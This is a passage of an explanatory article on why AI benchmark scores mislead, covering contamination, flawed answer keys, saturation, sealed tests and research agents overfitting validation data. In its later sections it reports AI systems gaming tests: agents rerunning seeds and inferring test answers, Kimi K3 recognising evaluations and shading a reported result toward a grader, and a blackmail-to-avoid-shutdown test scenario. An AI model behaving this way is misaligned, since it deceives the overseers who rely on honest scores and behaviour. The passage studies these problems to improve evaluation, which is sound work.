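5. They replace a fixed share of the questions in every round and never use a published question for scoring again.

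Any team that paid for the computing could enter a model. Validators would build a reputation through accurate work and face penalties for misconduct. The score reports would cover separate subjects, which would make it harder for a company to advertise only its best result.

The benefits would be much the same as those of the proposed LLM Olympiad, but more people would see the secret questions. If 50 validators read the whole test and each has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 40%. Giving each validator only a few questions would limit the damage from a leak, but fewer people would check each question.

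Validators could also work for the companies whose models they test, or secretly cooperate with them. A reputation system can punish a dishonest validator only if someone notices the dishonesty. Companies would have to let their closed models run in the sealed environment. Google has so far tried this only with an older, inexpensive model in the double-blind pilot. Wohnig and colleagues present PeerBench as an addition to open benchmarks and have built only a prototype.

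### What do the rules require?

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, calls for independent outside evaluation of models that could pose systemic risks, with exceptions, such as when a company cannot find qualified evaluators. California's SB 53, also from 2025, requires large developers to disclose to what extent outside evaluators took part in their assessments of catastrophic risk, but does not require them to use outside evaluators.

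Anthropic and other companies have also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with outside auditors or evaluators. According to Stanciuc, no standards existed as of September 2026 for what embedded evaluators may see or must report. Anthropic planned to propose by 15 December how governments could support such evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. The European code and the California law deal with serious risks, and neither requires a company to have anyone check the ordinary benchmark scores it advertises.

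## Which measurement errors do secret tests and outside checks miss?

If a test's answer key contains errors, everyone who runs the test on the same model can get the same wrong score. Suppose 100 of the 500 answers in the mathematics test's key are wrong. Model A can solve 80% of problems like these. It gets 320 of the 400 correctly keyed questions right and never matches a wrong answer in the key, so it scores 64%. Model B can solve only 70%, which gives it 280 marks, but it makes the same mistakes as the question writers on 50 of the other questions, so it scores 66%. The weaker model scores higher, and an outsider who reruns the test will get the same result.

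With a public test, A's developer can look at the questions A "failed" and complain, but with a sealed test the developer sees only the score.

### The second audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 tasks from bugs that programmers have already fixed in public Python projects. The model receives the bug report and the old code, and must write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. To create it in 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks from an earlier benchmark, then removed the faulty ones.

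OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, published in February 2026. The company picked out 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, or 82 of the 138:

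- **Tests that were too strict (49 tasks).** One task asks for a tool to read a certain kind of annotation in Python code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a correct repair that uses another name fails.
- **Tests of unmentioned features (26 tasks).** One original fix dealt with three bugs in a mathematics library. The task describes only one of them, but the tests check all three.
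- **Other flaws (7 tasks).**

The 59.4% error rate covers only tasks that OpenAI chose because a strong model kept failing them, so it doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of all 500. The true share could be higher because the audit left out the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably, which probably include any tasks whose tests are too lenient.

OpenAI also found contamination. It had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each model reproduced the original repair or exact details of the task description for some tasks. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks were affected, so we can't estimate from this result how much contamination may have inflated scores.

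The two faults make each other worse. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which is worth 6.2 points on a 500-task test. The tests for one of these tasks require a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description doesn't ask for. The model's reasoning included a statement that the project had added this parameter around version 4.1. A model that had not been trained on the project's release notes would probably have failed. On a sealed test built from unpublished code, nearly every model would fail such a task, so the scores would be too low but the ranking would be less distorted.

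### The replacement had similar faults

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with longer tasks, but has since withdrawn that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* examines SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks, on which the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 as broken. In a separate review, five engineers checked each flagged task, and this review classed 249 as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the 731 tasks are broken.

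Some of the broken tasks have tests so lenient that an incomplete repair passes, which makes scores too high. Others are unfair in the same ways as tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which makes scores too low. A reader who knows that 30% of tasks are broken therefore still can't tell whether to adjust a score up or down.

The best model passed many broken tasks. Its score of 80.3% means 587 passes, but the agents counted only 531 sound tasks, so at least 56 of the passes came from broken ones. The agents judged lenient tests to be the main fault in about 30 tasks. Even if the model passed all of those, at least about 26 passes came from tasks with unfair tests or misleading instructions. The model may have worked out the missing requirement from the surrounding code, guessed it, or remembered the original repair.

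OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so it has an interest in which ones other companies use. But the tasks it audited are public, and anyone can check its examples. Outsiders can't check the rest of the benchmark. According to the blog devtake, Scale AI, the company behind SWE-bench Pro, holds out 858 of the 1,865 tasks. If those were collected the same way, they probably have many of the same faults, and comparing scores on the public and held-out parts would not reveal them.

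### How Humanity's Last Exam attracted wrong answers

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions that are meant to require expert knowledge. Epoch AI reports that nearly 1,000 people wrote them, competing for $500,000 in prizes. FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for scientific research, audited the 321 chemistry and biology questions that have no images. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes how one of FutureHouse's agents searched the literature for evidence on each official answer, and outside experts also took part. Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%. For the remaining 20%, the verdict depended on how the question was interpreted.

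An answer that conflicts with a published paper may still be right, because the paper may be mistaken. The exam's makers ran their own check and found an error rate of about 18%. Even this lower figure is large for a test on which companies advertise gains of a few points.

The organisers kept only questions that certain leading models had failed. This helps explain the errors, because a question with a wrong official answer easily passes that filter. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong official answers, and the models solve 80% of the other 950. The filter removes 760 sound questions and keeps 190. It also keeps nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, because a model that answers one correctly is marked wrong. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to about 21%.

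Human experts could have removed these questions afterwards, but they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong or misleading*. FutureHouse published a smaller set of chemistry and biology questions that had passed its audit.

The makers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version of the exam with 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reported in October 2026 that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it. That score can't be compared with scores on the original exam, because the questions have changed.

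The organisers also keep a private set of questions to detect overfitting, according to the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*. That set can show whether a model has memorised the public questions. But if the private questions went through the same filter and quick review, a similar share of their answers is probably wrong. Equal scores on the two sets would then be no evidence that either answer key is right.

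Public access doesn't guarantee quick correction either. SWE-bench Verified had been public for 18 months when OpenAI published its second audit. Epoch AI itself corrected or removed 42% of FrontierMath's problems, although most of them were secret. A careful owner can still find mistakes in a secret test, but outsiders have to rely on the owner to look for them.

### A correct answer key for the wrong ability

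Even a test with a perfect answer key can have low construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Suppose the 500 mathematics questions are long stories in English. A model may fail a question because it misreads the story, so the score depends on reading as well as mathematics. Neither rerunning the test nor adding new questions in the same style can separate the two abilities.

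In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found weaknesses in how benchmarks defined the ability being tested, chose tasks to represent it and scored the answers. Only about 16% of the benchmark papers used statistical tests to compare models. Most of these weaknesses concern the design of the test, so they would remain even if the owner sealed the questions.

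Outsiders can judge a test's design only if the owner describes it. The American SAT is a useful comparison, because its questions are secret until students sit the test but a lot of evidence about it is public. Truong and colleagues point out that the College Board publishes studies of how well SAT scores predict university grades. A comparable study for a programming benchmark might check whether maintainers accept more repairs from models with higher scores.

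### Do private tests stay useful longer?

A benchmark becomes saturated when it no longer separates the best systems. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared 56 public text benchmarks with four private ones and found no reliable difference in saturation, although many people expect private tests to last longer because developers can't train on the questions. The benchmark's age and size mattered most, with older tests more saturated and those with more questions less so.

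Their saturation index compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the uncertainty of that gap. If the first model scores s₁ and the fifth s₅, then

SE = √(s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m)

index = exp(−((s₁ − s₅)/SE)²)

The index is 1 if the two scores are equal and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. In the usual formula for a standard error, m would be the number of questions, n, but Akhtar and colleagues use √n so that the largest benchmarks do not dominate the results. A test with 500 questions then counts as if it had about 22.

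On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the first model scored 99.2% and the fifth scored 98.2%. With m = 22.4, the standard error is 3.4 points and the index is 0.92, which the study calls very high saturation. With m = 500, the standard error is 0.7 points and the index is 0.14, which counts as low. The last column of this table repeats that calculation for all five of the study's worked examples.

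| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth | Published index | Index with m = n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.01 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.01 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.01 |

Akhtar and colleagues classed 29 of the 60 benchmarks as saturated, meaning an index of at least 0.7, but that count depends heavily on the choice of m. When they tried m = n, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of the study's five categories. The evidence that some benchmarks are more saturated than others is therefore stronger than the evidence that about half are saturated.

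The index also doesn't distinguish between leading models that have mastered a task and leading models that are all stuck. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the best models are indistinguishable and close to the highest possible score. But they use the best score so far as their estimate of the highest possible one, so the top model always appears to have reached it. The best models on LiveBench scored only about 79%, and Akhtar and colleagues suggest that these models may be stagnating there.

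### Why four private benchmarks settle little

In conference slides with the same title, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) list the protective effect of private test sets as a myth, but the study's four private benchmarks are too few to support that claim. Even if none of the four had been saturated, and all 29 saturated benchmarks had been public, the result would have missed the usual 5% standard for statistical significance, because chance would produce it about 6% of the time if privacy made no difference. The study compares index values as well as categories, which makes it more sensitive than this simple count, but four values are still too few to rule out a moderate benefit.

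The study also measured each benchmark at only one point in time. To find out whether private tests last longer, researchers would have to record how long each test took to saturate, and include those that had not saturated yet.

Saturation is also a different problem from inflation. A sealed test will saturate once several models can do everything on it, and its scores will still be accurate. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games may be an example. Contamination can make a test look less saturated. Suppose the best five models on the 500-question test score between 69% and 70%, which gives a saturation index of 0.99. If the leader then trains on leaked answers and rises to 76%, the index falls to about 0.8, and the benchmark seems to separate the models better because the leader's score is wrong.

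Humanity's Last Exam had low saturation in the study despite its faulty answers. A wide spread of scores shows that models differ in some way, but part of that difference may be how often they match the wrong answers in the key. For Akhtar and Reuel, the worst case is saturation on a test with known validity problems, because it gives people false confidence that they have settled what models can do.

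### The case for private-only benchmarks

The organisers of a discussion at the 2026 ICLR conference argue that benchmark owners should never publish their tests and should refresh them continuously. If a model has never seen a test, they write, "contamination becomes impossible by design". They also want such tests to cover whole families of abilities, to reveal weaknesses a narrow test would miss.

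This argument is right about contamination as long as the questions stay secret, which is difficult when closed models run on their developers' servers. An owner can want an uncontaminated test even if it won't last longer, so the saturation study doesn't undermine the argument. Refreshing the questions would also limit adaptive overfitting.

Keeping test questions private doesn't stop a developer from training a model on similar questions. A model that has practised on mathematics problems in a test's style may score 80% on both the public and the sealed questions, because the two sets come from the same source. The matching scores correctly suggest that the model hasn't memorised the public questions, but they don't measure how it would do on mathematics in another form.

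Suppose a different team writes a second test, and this model scores 65% on it. Other models that scored 80% on the first test score 75% on the second. Harder questions can explain the 5-point drop that all the models share. This model's further 10-point drop suggests that the practice helped mainly with the first test's style, though the model might instead be weaker at something only the second test covers.

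### Can uncertainty discourage narrow training?

In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong and colleagues ask how a test's owner could give developers a reason to train broadly. In their mathematical model, many kinds of task matter to society, but the owner knows only some of them. If the owner announces a fixed list, the developer has no reason to improve at anything else.

Now suppose the owner keeps the list secret and draws one kind of task at random. The developer does best by training for everything it believes might come up, including kinds of task the owner has never thought of. Truong and colleagues prove that the resulting loss to society is at most

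4B × TV

Here B is the largest difference between any two models' scores on a single kind of task. TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the developer's beliefs about the test are from what matters to society. It runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. The loss is zero if the developer expects the test to cover exactly what matters. But secrecy achieves nothing if the developer correctly guesses that the owner tests little besides algebra, because the developer will then train for algebra.

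A single task also gives a very noisy score. If a model's scores on different kinds of task have a standard deviation of 20 points, so does a score based on one task chosen at random. Averaging 16 tasks reduces this to about 5 points, but it also shows the developer 16 tasks in every round. After t rounds with k tasks each, out of N kinds that matter, the limit on the loss becomes

4B × kt/(kt + N)

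With 400 kinds of task and 100 rounds, the loss is at most 20% of its maximum if the owner uses one task per round and at most 80% if the owner uses 16. The actual loss may be much smaller.

The proposed remedy is for the test's owner to keep looking for gaps and add tasks to fill them, for example by collecting users' reports of failures that the test did not predict. Truong and colleagues simulated this with eight skills estimated from 48 models' answers to MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The simulated owner initially knew about only four of the skills. The loss kept growing over 200 rounds if the owner never added anything, but rose at first and then fell if the owner corrected the gaps.

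The simulation is evidence that the idea is coherent, but not that real companies would respond this way, because the simulated developer follows the theory's assumptions. Finding new kinds of task is also slow. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, Stanford's collection of language-model tests, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

### What outsiders lose, and how to give some of it back

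Besides hiding wrong answers, secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to diagnose failures or object to the choice of questions. It can also hide conflicts of interest. For example, Scale AI sells training data to AI developers and also runs private leaderboards. Truong and colleagues warn that if the test tasks resemble the data Scale AI sells, its customers could gain an advantage without seeing any test questions. An outsider would need to see both the test and the training data to check this.

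Without revealing its questions, the owner could report how often strong and weak models get each one right. If weak models give the official answer 40% of the time and strong ones only 5%, the official answer may be a common mistake. Truong and colleagues mention that specialists do similar statistical monitoring of SAT questions. Comparing models this way would work less well for Humanity's Last Exam, because the organisers began with questions that all the chosen models had failed.

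The owner could have outside experts with no stake in the results check 100 of the 500 sealed questions, chosen at random. If they find no wrong answers, the owner can be about 95% confident that the whole test contains at most 13 wrong answers, or 2.6%. The experts would have to sign confidentiality agreements, and the owner could retire the 100 questions afterwards if it feared a leak.

A random sample is best for estimating the error rate. To find as many errors as possible, auditors should start with the questions that strong models keep failing, as OpenAI did. OpenAI also says AI models have made this work much easier. But pasting a sealed test's questions into a commercial chatbot would expose them, so the test's owner would have to run an open-weight model on its own computers or arrange something like a secure enclave.

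If the owner retires and publishes a random fifth of the questions each year, anyone can check them for mistakes, and the error rate in that fifth is a fair estimate for the rest. But a company may have released a model, or a customer bought one, based on scores that turn out to be wrong a year later. The owner should save the models' answers so that it can recalculate the old scores when mistakes are found.

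**A second, independently written test** is the only one of the three that can reveal training for a particular style. It also helps with wrong answers and poor design, since a second team is unlikely to make all the same mistakes. It costs roughly twice as much, and when the two tests disagree, someone has to work out which is at fault. The second team should work from a written definition of the ability instead of copying the first team's questions, or it may reproduce the same narrow idea of mathematics.

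The table below compares these safeguards. "Rerun" means an outsider repeats the test with the same questions and scoring code, and "new questions" means questions from the same writers as the old ones.

| Error | Sealing the questions | Rerun by an outsider | New questions | Outside audit of questions and scoring | Second independent test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Prevents it unless questions leak | Misses it | Reveal it | May find how answers leaked | Can reveal it |
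| Adaptive overfitting | Helps only if the owner also limits scores | Misses it | Reveal it | Misses it | Can reveal it |
| Publishing the best of many attempts | Helps only if the owner also limits attempts | Reveals lucky runs, but not lucky questions | Remove the luck | Misses it unless there is a record of attempts | Removes the luck |
| Benchmark-specific optimisation | Helps only if the style is secret | Misses it | Miss it | Misses it | Can reveal it |
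| Wrong answer key | Can hide it | Misses it | Usually miss it | Reveals it | Can reveal it |
| Faulty scoring code | Can hide it | Misses it | Miss it | Reveals it | Can reveal it |
| Testing the wrong ability | Can hide it | Misses it | Miss it | Can reveal it | Can reveal it |
| Saturation | Unclear; only four private cases studied | Misses it | Help only if harder | May show that faulty questions set the ceiling | Helps only if it separates the best models |

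## How are held-out tests used when AI agents do the research or safety is being tested?

An AI agent doing machine-learning research writes training code, runs it, reads the score and tries something else, sometimes hundreds of times in a day. It can overfit to a validation set much faster than a person can. Luck inflates the best of many scores, as it did with the private variants on Chatbot Arena. If 200 equally good models have independent errors with a standard error of 2 points, the best score will exceed their true score by about 5.5 points on average.

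### How far do validation scores mislead research agents?

*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan et al., 2025) measured the problem on MLE-bench, which turns past Kaggle competitions into tasks for agents. The agents had 24 hours for each of 22 competitions. To judge an attempt, an agent trained a model on four-fifths of its data, scored it on the rest, and averaged the results over five such splits to get a validation score. It then submitted the attempt with the best validation score, and the researchers checked whether that attempt's test score would have won a Kaggle medal.

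Validation scores kept rising through the 24 hours, while test scores levelled off and fell slightly. The researchers then picked the attempt with the best test score from each agent's attempts. This raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on how the agent searched. When test scores guided the whole search as well, the gain was 9.4 to 16.6 percentage points.

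The agents had therefore often built a better model than the one they submitted. But these figures overstate what agents could achieve with a perfect validation score, because the same test was used both to select the attempt and to decide the medal.

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group at Meta, disputes the cause. It points out that earlier agents wrote their own scoring code and chose their own validation splits. A lucky split or a bug could make a poor attempt look excellent, and the agent would then build on it. In the new system, a separate program divides the data once, with 80% for training, 10% for scoring attempts during the search and 10% for choosing the final submission. The agents see scores from the search portion but not its answers.

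With this arrangement, the agents' average percentile rank among Kaggle competitors rose from 71.8% after 24 hours to 76.0% after 72. Without it, the rank stayed between 56% and 57%. (The paper's text gives the advantage as 13.0 and 18.4 points, although its table implies 15.0 and 19.7.) Choosing the final submission on the search portion worked almost as well as choosing it on the untouched portion, which suggests that the agents hadn't seriously overfitted to the search portion. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy evaluation caused most of the earlier trouble, though they expect true overfitting could appear as agents get more computing power. They removed the fixed splits, hidden answers and outside scoring at once, so the experiment can't show which of these helped most.

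An agent's instructions and its access to the validation data also matter. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* reports experiments with Claude agents on eight tasks, such as classifying images and training a small language model. Agents that learned only whether each new model beat the previous best did at least as well as agents that received full scores. When the researchers gave agents direct access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation result by any means, that result was more than 10% better than the held-out result at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

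The same experiments suggest a way to check an agent's work. A new agent received the training data and a very short description of the winning method, but not the validation data or the original code. It could largely reproduce the honest gains, but not gains from exploiting the validation set. This check flagged every checkpoint that had exploited the validation set, along with 9% of the honest ones.

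### A final test that the agent never sees

The safest rule is that the agent never sees the final test or any score from it, and the researchers run that test once, after the system is final. If the result disappoints them and they send the agent back to work, the test has become validation data and they need a new final test.

*LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to agents that build models to predict whether a patient will die during a hospital stay. It divides the patients into four separate groups. The agent trains its models on the first group, validates them on the second, and gets feedback on the soundness of its methods from the third. The fourth is used for a single final score, after the agent can no longer change anything.

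However, testing on a sealed group of patients cannot reveal the error that LeakBench is mainly about. Some columns in a hospital record, such as the length of the stay, contain information that doesn't exist yet when a doctor needs the prediction. The sealed patients' records have the same columns, so a model that relies on them will score well on the final test and then fail in a hospital. On LeakBench's artificial patient records, one such model scored 0.45 with the invalid columns and 0.27 without them, on a measure where guessing scores about 0.08 and a perfect model scores 1. The civil-war predictions that Kapoor and Narayanan corrected had a similar fault.

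DeepSeek Flash and GPT-6 Astra each chose invalid columns in all ten runs when their instructions did not forbid it. When the instructions explicitly limited them to information available at admission, neither did so in any of its ten runs, though ten runs without a failure are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 31%. In an earlier round in August 2026, DeepSeek-chat broke the explicit rule in nine of ten runs and GPT-4o in four.

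Bao and colleagues also wrote a program that traces each input to its source column and checks when the hospital recorded it. The program caught the invalid inputs even when they had misleading names. Independent clinicians still need to check its labels for when information becomes available, so LeakBench is more a testbed than a finished benchmark.

### Do agents' discoveries carry over to new data?

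In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which the agents could consult the test as often as they liked. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had nine Claude agents look for ways to train a strong model when the only labels come from a weaker one. They measured success as

gap recovered = (student − weak teacher)/(fully supervised student − weak teacher)

where each term is a test accuracy, and the fully supervised student is the same strong model trained on correct labels. If the weak teacher scores 60% and the fully supervised student 80%, a student that scores 79.4% has recovered 0.97 of the gap.

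The agents reached 0.97 on a dataset of chat preferences after 800 combined hours of work, which cost about $18,000. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning older methods and reached 0.23. But Wen and colleagues concede that letting the agents score as many submissions as they liked had in effect turned the test set into a validation set. Some agents trained the same model with many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score highest, and some inferred individual test answers from changes in the score. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours.

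The researchers therefore tried two of the discovered methods on datasets not used in the search. The best method worked on both mathematics and programming, while the other worked on mathematics but failed on programming. NeuronFeed's *Anthropic's Claude achieves 97% success rate in automated AI alignment research* reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming. Wen and colleagues also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. This was not the best method and had scored 0.78 on the chat data, so the result doesn't show that the best one would fail at that scale.

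On the mathematics data, agents found that the most frequent answer to a problem was often the correct one. Shortcuts like this also worked on the harder test questions, which shared the pattern, so harder questions of the same kind would not have been enough to detect them. Wen and colleagues recommend testing agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

A second Anthropic experiment, from August 2026, had more layers of protection. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, teams of five Claude agents trained small models to reduce one of ten problems, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents used scores from three to five public benchmarks to guide each search. They knew the benchmarks' names but never saw the questions, and they did not know about a further benchmark that the researchers held out.

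For all ten problems, the method with the best search score also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The researchers then used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, which they acknowledge made it a validation set for that choice. Their final test was Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents conversations to provoke bad behaviour in another. The chosen methods reduced bad behaviour for almost every problem and conversation length, including on models up to 4.7 times as large.

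This is better evidence than the 0.97 from the April experiment, because nobody had selected these methods by their Petri scores. Some of the hidden benchmarks were less new than others, though. The one for power seeking was a separate set of games taken from a benchmark that had guided the search. Using several benchmarks during the search also seems to have mattered, since gains from optimising on only one did not generalise. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating, and in 26 of those cases the agent had rerun the same model hoping to get a higher score by chance.

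In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and used Petri scores to guide the search. The resulting model reached 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. The search was now optimizing for Petri scores, so the 65% has the same weakness as any other validation score.

### Is checking a model different from training it on the check?

A developer can use a safety test either to decide whether to keep a model or to train the model until it passes. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (MacDermott, 2025) argues that the two uses lead to very different results.

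Suppose 200 of every 1,000 models produced by a developer's methods would seriously misbehave in use. A test flags 80% of these bad models and 10% of the good ones. It therefore passes 40 bad models and 720 good ones, so about 5% of the models that pass are bad.

Now suppose the developer trains every model on the test, and this teaches bad models to pass as often as good ones without otherwise improving them. If 90% of each group passes, that is 180 bad models and 720 good ones. Of the models that pass, 20% are bad, the same share as if the developer had used no test.

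The 20% figure assumes that training can easily turn a bad model that fails into a bad model that passes. MacDermott assumes this in his example and admits that nobody can derive it mathematically. The 5% figure requires the developer to discard each model that fails and produce the next one by a method chosen without regard to the result. One commenter objected that the methods may all share the same flaw, in which case making another model won't help. The test is also of little use if good models are rare. If 1% of models are good, and good ones are twice as likely to pass as bad ones, about 2% of the models that pass are good.

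Developers are more likely to revise an expensive model than to discard it. Suppose each revision removes whatever the test caught but leaves a bad model bad, with a new 20% chance of passing. After up to five rounds, 67% of the bad models and nearly all the good ones have passed, so about 14% of the passing models are bad. After up to ten rounds, about 18% are. The test has then lost most of its value, even though the developer never trained on its questions.

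Revisions that fix the underlying fault would give a better result. MacDermott accepts that developers can overfit to a validation set, but says this is much less of a problem in practice than overfitting in training. The Kaggle and ImageNet studies support that view for ordinary accuracy scores. They are weaker evidence about safety tests, which may contain few scenarios and measure behaviour that the developer knows how to suppress.

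A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues against strictly separating measures used for training from those used for checking. Almost any training objective has some connection to good behaviour. A developer therefore has to decide which measures do more good in training and which are more valuable held back, because its ability to judge the finished model depends on the measures it holds back.

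In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic used a test that places a model in a fictional dilemma where it could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on similar scenarios in which an assistant behaves well. Misbehaviour on the test fell from 22% to 15%, and to about 3% when the examples also explained the ethical reasoning. But this kind of training did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call the training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

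Training the model on conversations in which it advises a user facing an ethical dilemma improved the test score as much as training it on 28 times as much test-like material. The resulting model also did better on an automated audit. Because the conversations were so unlike the test, the improved score is more convincing evidence of a general change in the model.

### Which safety tests do developers keep out of training?

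According to Kutasov and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the only production models that Anthropic trained on scenarios resembling the blackmail test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmails on that test, but it misbehaves much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Comparing Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 only on blackmail would not show this difference.

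Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) argues that there was little significant contamination of its alignment assessment. The evidence for this looked weaker by August. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic published a Claude model's review of that month's risk report. The model pointed out that a mechanism for excluding data from training had failed repeatedly and that some evaluations had leaked into the training data. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. A policy of keeping safety tests out of training therefore works only as well as the filters that enforce it, which outsiders can't inspect.

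OpenAI also uses an alignment test that can block a model even from internal use, according to its September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra. Such a test prevents some harm if it works, but outsiders can't tell from it whether the developer had trained the model on similar scenarios.

Developers sometimes have good reason to use a safety test to improve a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that misbehaved during limited internal use in ways the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the incidents. It reports that improving the model on those tests led to safer behaviour in production. The tests were useful because they came from real work, but once OpenAI had used them to improve the model, the model's later behaviour in production was more independent evidence than its results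 on those tests.

### What if the model recognises the test?

A model may behave well on a safety test because it recognises that it is being tested, even if its developer never trained it on the questions. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*, from July 2026, examines the written reasoning from 2,544 runs of Kimi K3 on biology benchmarks. In about 61% of them, the model referred to a grader, a reference answer or how the test was constructed. The figure was 28% for Claude Sonnet 5, 10% to 14% for the GPT-5.6 models and zero for Grok 4.5.

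LatchBio then used a benchmark that measures whether models refuse dangerous requests in biology. Kimi K3 showed signs of test awareness in 26% of runs on tasks that mention an evaluation and in 29% of runs on tasks that don't mention evaluation or grading. In one run on a task with no such mention, it reasoned that the request was presumably a safety test of whether it would refuse. It refused, but that is weaker evidence about how it would treat a request it believed to be real.

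The reasoning sometimes affected the answer. In one run, Kimi K3 calculated a top result of 17.49 but reported 17.45, the result for the answer it predicted the question's author wanted. Runs that mentioned the evaluation tended to score lower and used about four times as much text. This doesn't prove that reasoning about a grader lowers scores, because difficult questions could cause both the reasoning and the lower scores.

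LatchBio found these cases by searching for keywords, so it missed reasoning that used other words. Some of its narrower categories may also include false alarms, since phrases such as "required fields" are common in ordinary programming. A model may recognise a test even if it never mentions a grader. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations appeared to largely distinguish evaluations from real use, although the effects on its behaviour had so far been modest.

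In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Schoen works at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, and Nitishinskaya works at OpenAI.

A model can recognise a test from its general form without having seen the questions, so keeping them secret does not solve this problem. An unlikely dilemma, an unusually tidy set of files or a request for an answer in a fixed format may be enough for the model to recognise a test. Suppose a model would misbehave in 10% of real situations of a certain kind, but recognises 80% of the test scenarios as tests and behaves well in all of those. The measured rate of misbehaviour would then be 2%. A sealed set of new scenarios in the same style would also give 2%, so comparing the public and sealed results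 would not show that the model behaves worse in real situations.

Tests that resemble ordinary use more closely should reduce the error. OpenAI recommends matching the kind and length of work that models do in deployment. A developer can also compare the test result with the model's behaviour in real use. If monitoring finds misbehaviour in 10% of comparable situations after a test measured 2%, the test was misleading. But the developer learns this only after people have started using the model, and only for misbehaviour that its monitors can detect.
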